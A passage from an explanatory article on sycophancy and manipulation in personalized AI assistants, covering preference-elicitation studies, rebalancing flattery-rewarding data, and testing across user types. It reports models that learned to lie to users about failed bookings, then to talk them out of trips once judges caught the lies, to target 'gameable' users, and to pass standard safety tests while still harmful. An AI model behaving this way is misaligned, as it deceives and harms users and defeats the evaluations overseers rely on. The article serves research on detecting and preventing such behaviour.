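1. The user sees varied examples of an AI agent's behavior and explains what is good or bad about each.
2. A language model guesses which features the user is relying on and suggests others to consider.
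3. The user says which of these matter and why.
4. The system asks about an example it is unsure how to judge.
5. A language model uses the whole conversation to judge new examples as that user would.

The study tested the system with 30 people from one university. Twenty-one judged whether an agent gathering apples was behaving respectfully, and nine judged what a self-driving car should do in moral dilemmas. The system predicted their judgments 9 to 12 percent more accurately than a version without the reflective conversation.

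Participants made those judgments after the conversation, which may have shaped their views as well as revealed them. Suggesting what someone should care about can also steer them, so the method could introduce some of the influence it is meant to prevent. The study didn't involve flattery or any attempt to exploit the participants. Still, this kind of conversation could help determine how much of the 1.4 is endorsed by B, which can't be inferred from B's choices alone.

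### Correcting the data

Developers can also check their existing comparisons for rewarded flattery. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend sorting the data by whether the user's claim was valid, what it concerned and whether the user seemed open to disagreement, then rebalancing it so that agreeing responses aren't preferred too often where correction was needed. They also recommend recruiting more representative annotators.

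Auditors would have to check each dataset separately. In Chatbot Arena, the preference for more agreeable answers grew from 7.8 points when stakes were low to 16.3 when they were high. In HH-RLHF, it shrank from 12.5 points to 2.9. Bhattacharjee and colleagues didn't train any models on rebalanced data, so the benefit of rebalancing is untested. Rebalancing is also more practical for pooled data than for one person's dozen comparisons, some of which may contain no claim to agree or disagree with.

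Williams and colleagues tested two countermeasures during training, though only with simulated users. In some runs they mixed standard safety data into their chatbots' training data, and in others they used language models as judges to remove harmful conversations that users had approved. Neither method solved the problem. The safety data did little to reduce the harmful behavior, even when it made up most of the training data, but it improved scores on standard safety tests. A developer relying on those tests would have had more confidence in a model that was still harmful.

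The judges helped more, but they sometimes led the model to subtler harm. In the booking setting, they stopped the model from lying about failed bookings, and it learned to talk users out of their trips instead. The judges could remove only the harm they recognized, and they recognized obvious encouragement of harm much more easily than a discouraging remark about the weather. Even when a judge correctly removed the worst conversations, the model could learn harmful behavior from the borderline ones that remained.

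### Testing with different kinds of user

A model that treats most users well but harms a few can pass a test that measures only the average rate of harm. Suppose that 2 percent of users are gameable, and that a model gives harmful advice to 80 percent of them but only 1 percent of everyone else. The overall rate is 2.6 percent. In 200 conversations with random users, a tester would expect about five harmful replies, compared with two from a model that gave harmful advice to 1 percent of all users. Chance could easily produce that difference. If the tester instead sampled 100 users from each group, they would expect about 80 harmful replies to the gameable users and one to the others.

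The best comparison keeps the request the same and changes only the information about the user. Testers should expect some differences, since one user may want shorter answers than another. The facts, the safety advice and the willingness to correct a mistake should stay the same.

In an example from Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 14 real models agreed inappropriately 34 percent of the time when the user's message discouraged disagreement, compared with 14 percent when it invited disagreement, even though the models had no profile of the user.

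Testers also have to know which differences between users to look for. Williams and colleagues showed that a model could learn to target people by their favorite color, which few testers would think to vary. Testing with real stored profiles would cover such cues better than inventing a list of vulnerable types.

Laboratories have mostly approached manipulation in other ways. In 2024, El-Sayed and colleagues at Google DeepMind listed possible measures, including evaluations, monitoring, classifiers that flag manipulative text, and inspection of a model's internal workings. In September 2025 the company added harmful manipulation to the dangerous capabilities covered by its Frontier Safety Framework. The threshold for this capability concerns a model's power to change what people believe and do when the stakes are high. OpenAI had removed persuasion from the risks tracked in its framework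 that April. A model could fall below a capability threshold because it is a mediocre persuader overall, yet still give its worst advice to the users most likely to reward it.

The profile experiment by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, which Meta published in October 2026, is closer to what this problem requires because it changed only the profile, not the message. But it scored a single reply to each synthetic user's message, so it couldn't show how an assistant treats a person over months.

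Outsiders would find it hard to run a more realistic test. Williams and colleagues point out that language models can detect some of the harmful behavior if they check replies to prompts like those used in training, but normally only the developer has those prompts. For a personalized assistant, they include users' conversations and profiles. An independent auditor would need access to records that privacy safeguards are meant to keep from outsiders, or would have to trust the developer to run the test.
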